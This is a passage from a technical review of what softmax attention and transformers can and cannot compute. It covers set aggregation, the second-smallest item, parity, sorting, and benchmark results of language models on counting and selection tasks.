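For example, {9, 1} gives (1, 9) and {5, 4} gives (4, 5). Sorting the four numbers and keeping the smallest two gives (1, 4), so the second-smallest number is 4. This rule also handles ties, because sorting keeps both copies of a repeated number.

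A network with a fixed aggregator encodes each item, aggregates the codes and decodes the result. Ong and Veličković prove that this reproduces another monoid on every finite collection only if decoding the code of a single item returns that item, and decoding an aggregate gives the same result as decoding its parts and then combining them with that monoid's operation.

The maximum can't meet these conditions because of ties. The maximum of a code and itself is the same code, so the decoder receives identical input for one 5 and for two 5s, but it would have to return (5, ∞) for one 5 and (5, 5) for two.

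A sum can preserve enough information to find the second-smallest number, but only with an awkward decoder. If we encode the number *v* as 1,000 to the power *v*, the set {1, 1, 2} adds up to 1,002,000. Each group of three digits gives the number of copies of one value, so a decoder could read the second-smallest number from the digits. With integers up to 255, however, the sum can have 766 digits, and the answer may depend on any of them. Ong and Veličković cite 2019 work by Wagstaff and colleagues showing that a decoder for sums may have to be highly discontinuous, which makes it hard for a network to learn.

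Parity poses a similar problem for sums, because the decoder must switch its answer at every whole number. Ong and Veličković cite a 2020 proof by Cohen-Karlik and colleagues that the number of neurons a sum-based network needs for parity grows in proportion to the size of the set. Parity has a simple monoid, a single bit combined by exclusive or, but the sum, the mean and the maximum don't match it.

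A softmax head is closely related to the sum, since it divides one sum, of weighted values, by another, of unnormalised weights.

### Training on sets of up to 16 integers

Ong and Veličković tested whether networks can learn the second-smallest task in practice. They generated 65,536 sets of integers for training, each with 1 to 16 integers between 0 and 255. A small network turned each integer into 128 numbers. An aggregator then combined the results, and another small network decoded the answer. The test sets had up to 200 integers, with 1,024 sets at each size.

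The experiments compared three types of aggregator. The fixed ones were the sum, the maximum and PNA, which combines several fixed aggregators. The recurrent one was a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which reads the items one at a time and updates a memory. The third type was a learned rule for combining two vectors, which the network applied in a balanced tree, first to pairs of items, then to pairs of results, and so on. One version of this rule was also penalized during training whenever the grouping of the items changed the result.

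| Aggregator | Sizes 1 to 16 | Size 32 | Size 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 99.6% | 99.8% | 91.2% |
| Learned pairwise rule, with grouping penalty | 99.7% | 99.7% | 82.2% |
| Learned pairwise rule | 99.7% | 99.2% | 44.3% |
| PNA | 96.1% | 79.4% | 11.0% |
| Maximum | 90.1% | 72.3% | 6.9% |
| Sum | 84.5% | 26.1% | 4.5% |

The fixed aggregators performed poorly even at the training sizes. At size 200 they did worse than a network that always answers 1. Such a network would be right on 28% of sets, because the second-smallest of 200 random integers in this range is usually very small.

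Ties contributed to the errors but can't explain most of them. The smallest integer appears more than once in about 3% of sets of 16 and 34% of sets of 200. A maximum that failed only on ties would still have been right about 66% of the time on sets of 200.

The learned pairwise rule without the penalty lost accuracy at sizes equal to powers of two, where the tree gains a level. Its accuracy at size 200 was 44.3% according to the paper's table and 28.7% according to its text, both far below the GRU's. The GRU was much slower on large sets because it can't process the items in parallel. A training epoch on sets of 200 took 397 seconds, compared with 79 for the pairwise rule with the penalty.

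The experiment didn't include softmax attention, but Veličković and colleagues cite it in the introduction to their paper on softmax as a sign that the second-smallest item may be hard to learn to find even at the training sizes. The result is relevant to the two extremes of a single attention head, because the maximum behaves like a head at very low temperature and the mean like one with equal scores. It provides no evidence about a trained softmax head, several heads together or two layers of attention. The experiment also used only one aggregation step, the setting in which the second-smallest item is hardest to find.

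### The parameters that one head needs

Yu and colleagues provide a theorem about softmax itself in *InfoFlow*. The input is a list of *T* numbers between 0 and 1. A feedforward network turns each number into a vector with *n* entries, one head averages the vectors, and a second feedforward network computes the answer from the average. The head's scores never fall as the numbers rise, so the item with the *k*-th highest score is the *k*-th largest number. If *k* is at least 2 and the answer is always within ε of the right number, the network must have at least on the order of

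(1/ε)^((*T* − *k*)/(*n* + 1) − 1)

parameters.

The proof uses a counting argument:

1. The head's output depends on the list only through *n* + 1 totals, one for each entry of the vectors and one for the weights.
2. Set the top *k* − 1 numbers to 1, and let each of the others take many possible values in its own small interval below one half. The number of possible lists grows exponentially with *T*, while the number of totals stays the same.
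3. Some two lists must therefore have almost identical totals. Replace the numbers on which they agree with 0. The totals are still almost identical, but the *k*-th largest numbers now differ by at least 4ε.
4. The second feedforward network has to turn a tiny difference in its input into a difference of at least 2ε in its output. The theorem limits every weight to at most 1, so each unit can amplify only a little, and the network needs many units.

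The table uses *k* = 2 and *n* = 6, the number of entries per head in one of Yu and colleagues' trained networks. The last two columns show the minimum number of units in the second feedforward network, calculated from the constants in the proof.

| Items | Exponent | Growth of the bound when the error shrinks tenfold | Units at ε = 0.00001 | Units at ε = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3.29 | 1,900 times | about 210 | about 580,000 |
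| 64 | 7.86 | 72 million times | about 6 billion | about 6 × 10¹⁷ |

The units grow slightly faster than the exponents suggest, because the proof yields *T* − *k* + 1 where the theorem states *T* − *k*.

Doubling the list therefore greatly increases the number of units needed for high precision, but the result is weaker at ordinary precision. At ε = 0.0001, the lower bound is only 26 units for 64 items and zero for 32. For 64 items, the result doesn't apply when the error is above about 0.00025. The bound also depends on the limit on the weights, because units with larger weights can amplify more. The exponent falls as the head's vectors get longer. With 64 entries, as in the original transformer, it stays at or below zero up to 67 items.

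The theorem applies to one head and an error limit that must hold for every list. It therefore doesn't contradict the one-layer method with two heads per binary digit. A network could also do well on typical lists while failing on the few that the proof constructs.

### One layer against two

Another theorem in *InfoFlow* compares networks of different depths on the pairwise task described earlier, which asks for the smallest value of 2(1 + *x*·*y*) over all pairs of items *x* and *y*. For points on a sphere, this measures how close any two points come to being exactly opposite. A one-layer network with *H* heads needs at least on the order of (1/ε)^((*T* − *H* − 1)/(*H*(*n* + 1) + 1) − 1) parameters. With *H* = 1 and *n* = 6, the exponent is 2.75 for *T* = 32 items and 6.75 for *T* = 64. A two-layer network with one head per layer needs only on the order of 1/ε parameters for any number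 of items, if it can multiply its attention scores by a large enough constant.

Shrinking the error tenfold multiplies the two-layer network's parameters by about 10 and the one-layer bound for 64 items by 5.6 million. Yu and colleagues don't prove the same separation for the second-largest item. But the plan in which each position first finds its best rival also has two rounds, so two layers with one head each should be enough there too if the network has suitable position codes.

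The number of heads still matters in networks with more than one layer. Yu and colleagues trained two-layer networks on lists of 64 items to output the sum of *D* maxima, each the largest value of a different formula over all pairs of items. For *D* = 2, networks with two heads in each layer had an error of 0.00006, on a scale where 1 is the error of the best constant answer. Removing one head from the first layer raised the error to 0.059, and removing one from the second raised it to 0.037. The effect was smaller for *D* = 6, where the same removals raised the error from 0.0020 to 0.0063 and 0.0077.

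Tasks that compare three items at once were much harder. Yu and colleagues asked networks to find the three points whose sum is closest to zero. The error rose from about 0.001 for lists of 3 points to 0.85 for 16 and 0.985 for 64, and doubling the heads or the size of the vectors made almost no difference. Comparing pairs is enough to find the second-largest item, so that task doesn't belong in this group.

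### Recovering the top token and the runner-up

Yu and colleagues also examined what attention retains in trained networks. They trained two-layer networks on lists of 64 items, then looked at the vector at each position after the first attention layer. For each head, they fitted one linear map to reconstruct the item with the highest score from that vector, and another to reconstruct the item with the second-highest score. They compared both results with those for the same networks before training.

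For the top-scoring item, training reduced the average reconstruction error from 0.37 to 0.031, about 8% of its initial value, in a network with six heads per layer. In networks with only five heads in the first layer, the error fell to between 34% and 78% of its initial value, depending on the head.

Training made little difference to the error in finding the second-largest item. After training, the error was between 0.39 and 0.42 for every head in every network, or 78% to 109% of its initial value. Yu and colleagues see this as confirmation that softmax attention retains only the top-scoring item.

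The training task doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because it never required the runner-up. It belongs to a family that Yu, Bao and colleagues (2025) defined in *The Effect of Attention Head Count on Transformer Approximation*. The answer to each task in the family combines *D* numbers, each the lowest or highest value of some function over the items. Their simplest example is the sum of a list's maximum and minimum. The networks in the reconstruction experiment trained on a task with *D* = 6. Each of the six numbers depends on a single item, so a network with six heads can assign one head to each number and ignore every runner-up.

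Training didn't require the networks to retain the second-ranked item, so its absence doesn't show that they couldn't learn to. Testing that would require a task whose answer depends on the second-ranked item. Reconstruction with a linear map could also miss information that a feedforward network could extract.

### Sorting by repeatedly finding the next item

Sorting comes closer to such a test, because a network that writes out a list in order has to produce the second-smallest item at its second step. It also avoids the contradiction between {1, 2} and {1, 2, 3}. The query at each step comes from the number the network has just written, so the scores can depend on both that number and the candidate. The network needs the smallest number in the list that is larger than the current one, and it can use the current number to determine what to exclude.

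In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to sort 16 different integers, usually between 1 and 256, and tested them on lists of up to 256 integers. The networks had two layers with one head each and no position information. The integers in each list were all different, so the networks didn't have to count copies. Gatmiry and colleagues note that a single layer without position information cannot do this.

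All the trained networks sorted lists of 16 perfectly, but in different ways. When Gatmiry and colleagues removed the second attention layer, some networks kept full accuracy and the others fell to almost zero. They call the first group single-stage and the second two-stage. Two-stage networks sorted much longer lists almost perfectly, while single-stage networks failed on them.

The difference comes from how close together the numbers are. The average gap between neighbours in a sorted list is about 15 for 16 integers out of 256, 2 for 128 integers and 1 for all 256. A list of 16 contains about one pair of consecutive integers on average, and a list of 128 contains about 64. Single-stage networks made errors on runs of consecutive integers even at their training length, but random lists of 16 rarely contain long runs. Among networks trained on 32 integers, the single-stage ones got 89% of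 the steps right on a list of 32 consecutive integers, and the two-stage ones got all of them right.

In a single-stage network, the attention head spreads its weight over several numbers just above the current one, and the feedforward networks appear to pick the right one from this mixture. At the training length, about 3.6 numbers got more than 4% of the weight. On lists eight times as long, this rose to 8.7, more than the later parts of the network had received in training.

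In two-stage networks, the first layer mostly handles small gaps and the second handles larger ones. After Gatmiry and colleagues removed the second attention layer, most of these networks could still find the next number when it was only 1 higher, although they could no longer sort whole lists. When the researchers forced the second layer to attend to a different number, the network's answer almost always changed to that number. Redirecting the first layer had little effect at gaps of 20 or more.

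At medium gaps, the first layer also seems to help the second by giving it an approximate upper limit for the next number. The second layer then has to rank only the numbers between the current one and that limit. In the two-stage networks, the second layer attended most to the correct number about 99.5% of the time, compared with 86% for the first layer. The first layer also spread its weight less as lists grew, with 3.1 numbers above the 4% threshold at eight times the training length. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that this narrower search may counteract dispersion. But lists can't exceed 256 items because the integers are all different, so the experiment doesn't reach the unlimited lengths that the proofs of dispersion cover.

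Small differences in the random starting weights determined which algorithm a network learned. With integers up to 128 and equally large starting weights in both layers, 26% of networks learned the two-stage algorithm. Starting the second layer with weights 30% larger raised this to 100%, and starting the first layer with weights 20% larger lowered it to zero. A larger range of integers made two-stage solutions more common, while longer vectors made single-stage ones more common.

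Single-stage networks failed only when they had one head per layer. With two heads per layer, every network sorted longer lists, even those with only one layer, so sorting long lists does not require depth.

A single-stage solution sometimes extends better to longer lists than a two-stage one. Gatmiry and colleagues trained the same kind of network to find the minimum of 16 integers between 1 and 4,096, this time allowing repeats, and the single-stage networks did better on longer lists. The two-stage networks failed when many numbers were close to the minimum, which happens more often as lists grow. The single-stage networks could handle those lists but made more errors on lists with repeated numbers.

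## What pretrained language models do on these tasks

Unlike the small networks in the earlier experiments, which learned one task from examples, a pretrained language model has learned from large amounts of text and reads the task in its prompt. It may already have heads that can select or count, but they were not trained specifically for this task. Researchers have measured attention weights inside such models, but more often they have only checked the answers.

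### Attention in Gemma 2B as a list grows

Veličković and colleagues asked Gemma 2B for the maximum of a list of numbers, using lists of different lengths, and measured the entropy of the attention weights in each first-layer head. The entropy rose with the length of the list, as expected from the limited spread of scores in Gemma's heads.

This shows dispersion in a real language model, but not that the model's answers get worse. Entropy can rise even if the right item keeps its weight. If a head gives the right item 90% of the weight and divides the rest evenly, its entropy rises from 0.60 with 16 items to 1.16 with 4,096, but the right item still makes up 90% of the output.

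The first layer is also an unlikely place to find the maximum. Gemma gives its answer after the last token of the prompt, a colon. In the first layer, the query at that position depends only on the colon, because no information from other tokens has reached it yet. A first-layer head would therefore assign the same scores if the prompt asked for the minimum. Any head that selects the maximum because of the question must be in a later layer.

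A number can also take up several tokens. A head that reads a three-digit maximum may need to attend equally to all three digits, which gives an entropy of 1.10. A head that attends to only one digit has an entropy of 0 but is less useful here.

### Fine-tuning Gemma 2B with adaptive temperature

For the same reason, Veličković and colleagues' entropy formula did not work well when they added it to a pretrained language model only at test time. They had fitted it to a network in which each item was a single vector, so it pushes heads towards a single token.

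They therefore replaced softmax with the adaptive version in every head of Gemma 2B, then fine-tuned the model so that its queries and keys could adjust. They fine-tuned a second copy the same way with ordinary softmax. The tasks came from CLRS-Text, a 2024 benchmark by Markeeva and colleagues that turns thirty textbook algorithms, such as sorting and graph search, into text problems of adjustable size. The tests included problem sizes absent from the training data.

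The adaptive version did better on nearly all of the thirty algorithms and worse on a few, including heapsort, bubble sort and Kruskal's algorithm for spanning trees. Veličković and colleagues point out that these three produce very long texts, longer than those they had fitted the formula to. This could matter because the formula's correction disappears once a head's entropy exceeds about 5.9, the level it reaches when it spreads its weight evenly over about 380 tokens. The most dispersed heads therefore go back to a temperature of 1.

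Because the two copies differ only in their softmax, the improvement must come from the adaptive temperature. But the change affected every head throughout fine-tuning, so it may have made the tasks easier to learn as well as keeping attention sharper on larger problems.

### Five language models that answer at once

Altabaa and colleagues gave the tasks from their experiments on small transformers to GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The newest of these models dates from March 2026. Each prompt defined the task in words, gave three solved examples with 12 items each, and posed a problem with 8 to 128 items. They used 128 problems at each size. They switched reasoning off so that the models answered without writing intermediate steps, as the theories assume.

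A task counted as solved if at least one model reached 90% rescaled accuracy at 128 items. For parity, this means at least 122 right answers out of 128.

| Task | Small transformers trained on the task | Best language model, no reasoning, 128 items | GPT-5 with reasoning, 128 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are all the bits 1? | solved | solved | solved |
| Majority | solved | not solved | solved |
| Lookup by position number | solved | not solved | solved |
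| Parity | not solved, even at 8 bits | not solved | solved |
| Parity of two named positions | not solved | not solved | solved |
| Is a given connection in the list? | not solved when scored only on the final answer | solved | solved |

The results on majority are the most surprising, because the small transformers learned this task but the language models managed it only on short strings. Majority needs much less accurate counting than parity. Suppose a model counts the 1s in a 128-bit string correctly half the time and is otherwise off by one, equally often in each direction. It would get over 96% of majority questions right, because an error of one matters only when the count is next to the halfway mark. It would get 50% of parity questions right, the same as guessing. The five models also failed on majority, so if they counted at all, their counts were less accurate than this.

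The two tasks that the models solved require them to detect a single item. When the task was to check whether all 128 bits are 1, the strings containing a 0 had only 1.4 zeros on average. A head can look for a 0, whose margin over the 1s does not have to shrink as the string gets longer. Checking whether a connection is in a list is similar, since the model only needs to match the names in the question. Ordinary text gives language models a lot of practice at matching names, which may be why they succeeded where the small transformers failed.

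Altabaa and colleagues also compared these results with the predictions of the seven theories. C-RASP, the counting language, matched best, with correct predictions on 12 of the 17 tasks. But the models solved only two tasks, so predicting that every task is hard would have been correct on 15. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about which theory best describes language models.

Hahn's impossibility theorems also don't explain the failures at 128 bits, because they apply only to far longer inputs. Either pretraining did not produce weights that compute parity on 128 bits, or the prompt did not elicit that computation.

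### The same prompts with reasoning

Altabaa and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, which lets it write intermediate steps before answering. It solved most tasks, including parity and majority, at every size up to 128. The exceptions were binary addition, matching brackets, and checking whether three named bits are all 1.

If GPT-5 worked through a string one bit at a time, it would have to make an error in at most about one step in 2,400 to get 95% of 128-bit parities right. That accuracy does not contradict the proofs about a single pass, because GPT-5 makes another pass for every token it writes.

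Failures are harder to interpret when a model reasons, because it can reach its token limit before it answers. On binary addition, GPT-5 reached its limit in 3% to 25% of responses, depending on the format, and these counted as wrong. Excluding them would have raised accuracy by as much as 58 points at some sizes, but would not have changed which tasks counted as solved. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026), which includes parity among its tasks, also counts an answer as wrong if the reasoning exceeds 32,768 tokens. In that study, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on such tasks wrote much shorter and more regular reasoning for parity than the larger Qwen3-32B, which lacked this training. Some of the tokens that general-purpose models use on parity are therefore unnecessary.

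### Lists of up to 512 numbers

*SepSeq* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, on lists of 2 to 512 numbers. In the maximum and minimum tasks, the model had to give the number's position in the list. Accuracy fell as the lists got longer. The researchers then replaced every sixteenth separator with a line break, which leaves the number of tokens unchanged.

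| Task | Ordinary list | With line breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the largest integer | 75.3% | 92.4% |
| Position of the smallest integer | 74.3% | 93.0% |
| Position of the largest decimal | 63.9% | 81.0% |
| Number of 1s in a list of bits | 42.7% | 76.7% |
| Position of the last 1 in a list of bits | 38.8% | 86.6% |

Sun and colleagues attribute the failures to dispersion. They found that tokens after a line break attend strongly to the break, which reduces the weight on earlier parts of the list. They argue that this helps the model focus on one segment at a time.

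Another explanation, that line breaks help the model work out position numbers, fits the table at least as well. The last 1 in a list of random bits is usually within a few places of the end, so finding it involves no ranking, and the difficult part is working out its position number. This is much easier with line breaks, because the model can count the lines, multiply by 16 and add the remainder. Finding the position of the last 1 was also the task that improved the most. The position of the largest integer requires the same calculation, so the improvement there may also come from better position numbers. Lower weight on earlier segments would not help the model find a maximum in one of them.

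The test also does not separate answers given immediately from answers reached through written steps. Several of the models reason before answering, and the average response to an ordinary list was 3,375 tokens long. This may be why adding an instruction to think step by step did not improve average accuracy, which fell from 51.6% to 49.0% over ten tasks, six synthetic and four more realistic.

Running code helped more. In a separate comparison on the ten tasks, accuracy rose from 53.25% to 78.90% when the model wrote a program and the computer ran it, and to 84.45% when the list also had line breaks. A program counts and compares without error, but the model still has to copy the list into it. When Sun and colleagues asked models to copy lists of more than 256 decimals, only 14% of the copies were exact.

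Copying matters less when the input is short. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) asked models to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100% on long numbers for every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution. Without code execution, Gemini 2.5 Pro declined too. Models told to write only the answer may still reason first, so the results for models such as GPT-5 may not come from a single pass.

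### Correct counts inside a model that answers wrongly

Some counting failures happen even though the model's internal vectors largely retain the information needed to count correctly. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) asked Qwen 2.5-32B how many items were in lists of 3 to 15 items. At three odd lengths, it was right 5%, 25% and 0% of the time. The researchers fitted a linear map from the vector in layer 63, near the end of the network, to the number of items. After rounding, the result was right at least 85% of the time at every length except 12, where it was right 75% of the time.

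The attention layers had therefore gathered enough information to give the count, but the later steps did not turn it into the right answer. The researchers fitted the linear map using the correct counts, so it shows that the information was present, not that the model used it. A test that checked only the answers would have recorded this as a failure to count.

Newer models do well at these lengths. In *The Position Curse* (2026), the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 counted lists of up to 20 items with 78% accuracy, the 4-billion version with 96% and the 9-billion version with 100%. Dispersion and limited precision should cause little difficulty at 20 items, so the larger versions probably scored higher because they had better learned a task that smaller transformers could also perform.

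*Text Analytics Evaluation Framework* (2026) asked models for totals over collections of short social media texts. Numerical accuracy fell beyond 500 texts for all types of model, and even the strongest made more errors as the collections approached 1,000. The paper calls this an architectural bottleneck, but the models also have to judge each text before adding up the results. A model that misjudges one text in a hundred makes about ten mistakes in 1,000, so its total will usually be wrong even if it adds perfectly. To test whether the architecture is responsible, we would need to measure how much of the error remains when the judgements are given in the input.

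### Choosing among many options, and the second-largest item

*Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) tested selection on more ordinary questions, where the model chooses the right answer from a long list of options. Accuracy fell in several model families as the list grew, with lists of up to 640 options. In Llama-3.1-8B, the right answer's score fell faster than the wrong answers' scores, so its lead shrank. Written reasoning, self-criticism, solved examples and comparing the options in pairs raised accuracy in some cases, but accuracy still fell as the number of options grew.

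Dispersion could produce this pattern, but these scores are for complete answers, not for the inputs to an attention head. Adding options also makes it more likely that a wrong one is nearly right, which would make the choice harder for any method.

There is little evidence on how well current models find the second-largest item. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested 101 models on 44 kinds of generated problem. Its 29 easy tasks include finding the maximum and the second-largest number in lists of up to 100 numbers. The second-largest is defined as the largest value below the maximum, so copies of the maximum don't count. The models could write out their steps.

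GPT-5 averaged 97.31% on the easy tasks, and Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters averaged 50.24%. We can learn little about any one task from an average over 29. GPT-5 would have the same average if it were perfect on 28 tasks and right only 22% of the time on the second-largest number. GPT-5 also used tools, and Srivastava and colleagues report that its accuracy over all the tasks, including the harder ones, fell by 16.81% without tools. To test whether language models find the second-largest item harder than the maximum, as the theory for a single head suggests, researchers would have to use the same lists for both tasks, switch off reasoning and tools, and vary the length of the lists.

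### Tokenisation, training data and wording

In the experiments with small transformers, researchers could change one part of the network and leave everything else the same. Two pretrained models usually differ in architecture, tokeniser, training text and fine-tuning. A pretrained model's failure therefore can't be attributed to attention without further evidence.

The tokeniser determines how many tokens a head has to process. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, a list of eleven common English words takes up 11 tokens in Qwen's tokeniser, while a list of eleven random strings takes up 49, so the model has to work out where each random string ends. Tokenisation can also make it harder to find the maximum. Some tokenisers split 987 and 1012 into single digits, and a head that compared the first digits would choose 987.

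Training data can make a model favour certain answers regardless of the input. In the same paper, the most common wrong answers from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model were 10, 12 and 11. Like Qwen's, its errors depended on whether the length was odd or even. Lists of ten or twelve are common in ordinary text, which may explain part of this pattern. A model with the same architecture but different training text might make different errors.

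The wording of a prompt can affect a model's accuracy even when the model reasons at length. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on pairs of logic problems with the same meaning but different wording, based on the relations "front" and "behind". Low reasoning effort raised accuracy on the original wording by 20.6 points compared with no reasoning, and medium and high effort gave nearly perfect results up to a problem size of 1,024. At size 2,048, with high effort, the model solved 94% of the problems in the original wording and 65% in the equivalent wording, although none of its responses ran out of tokens.
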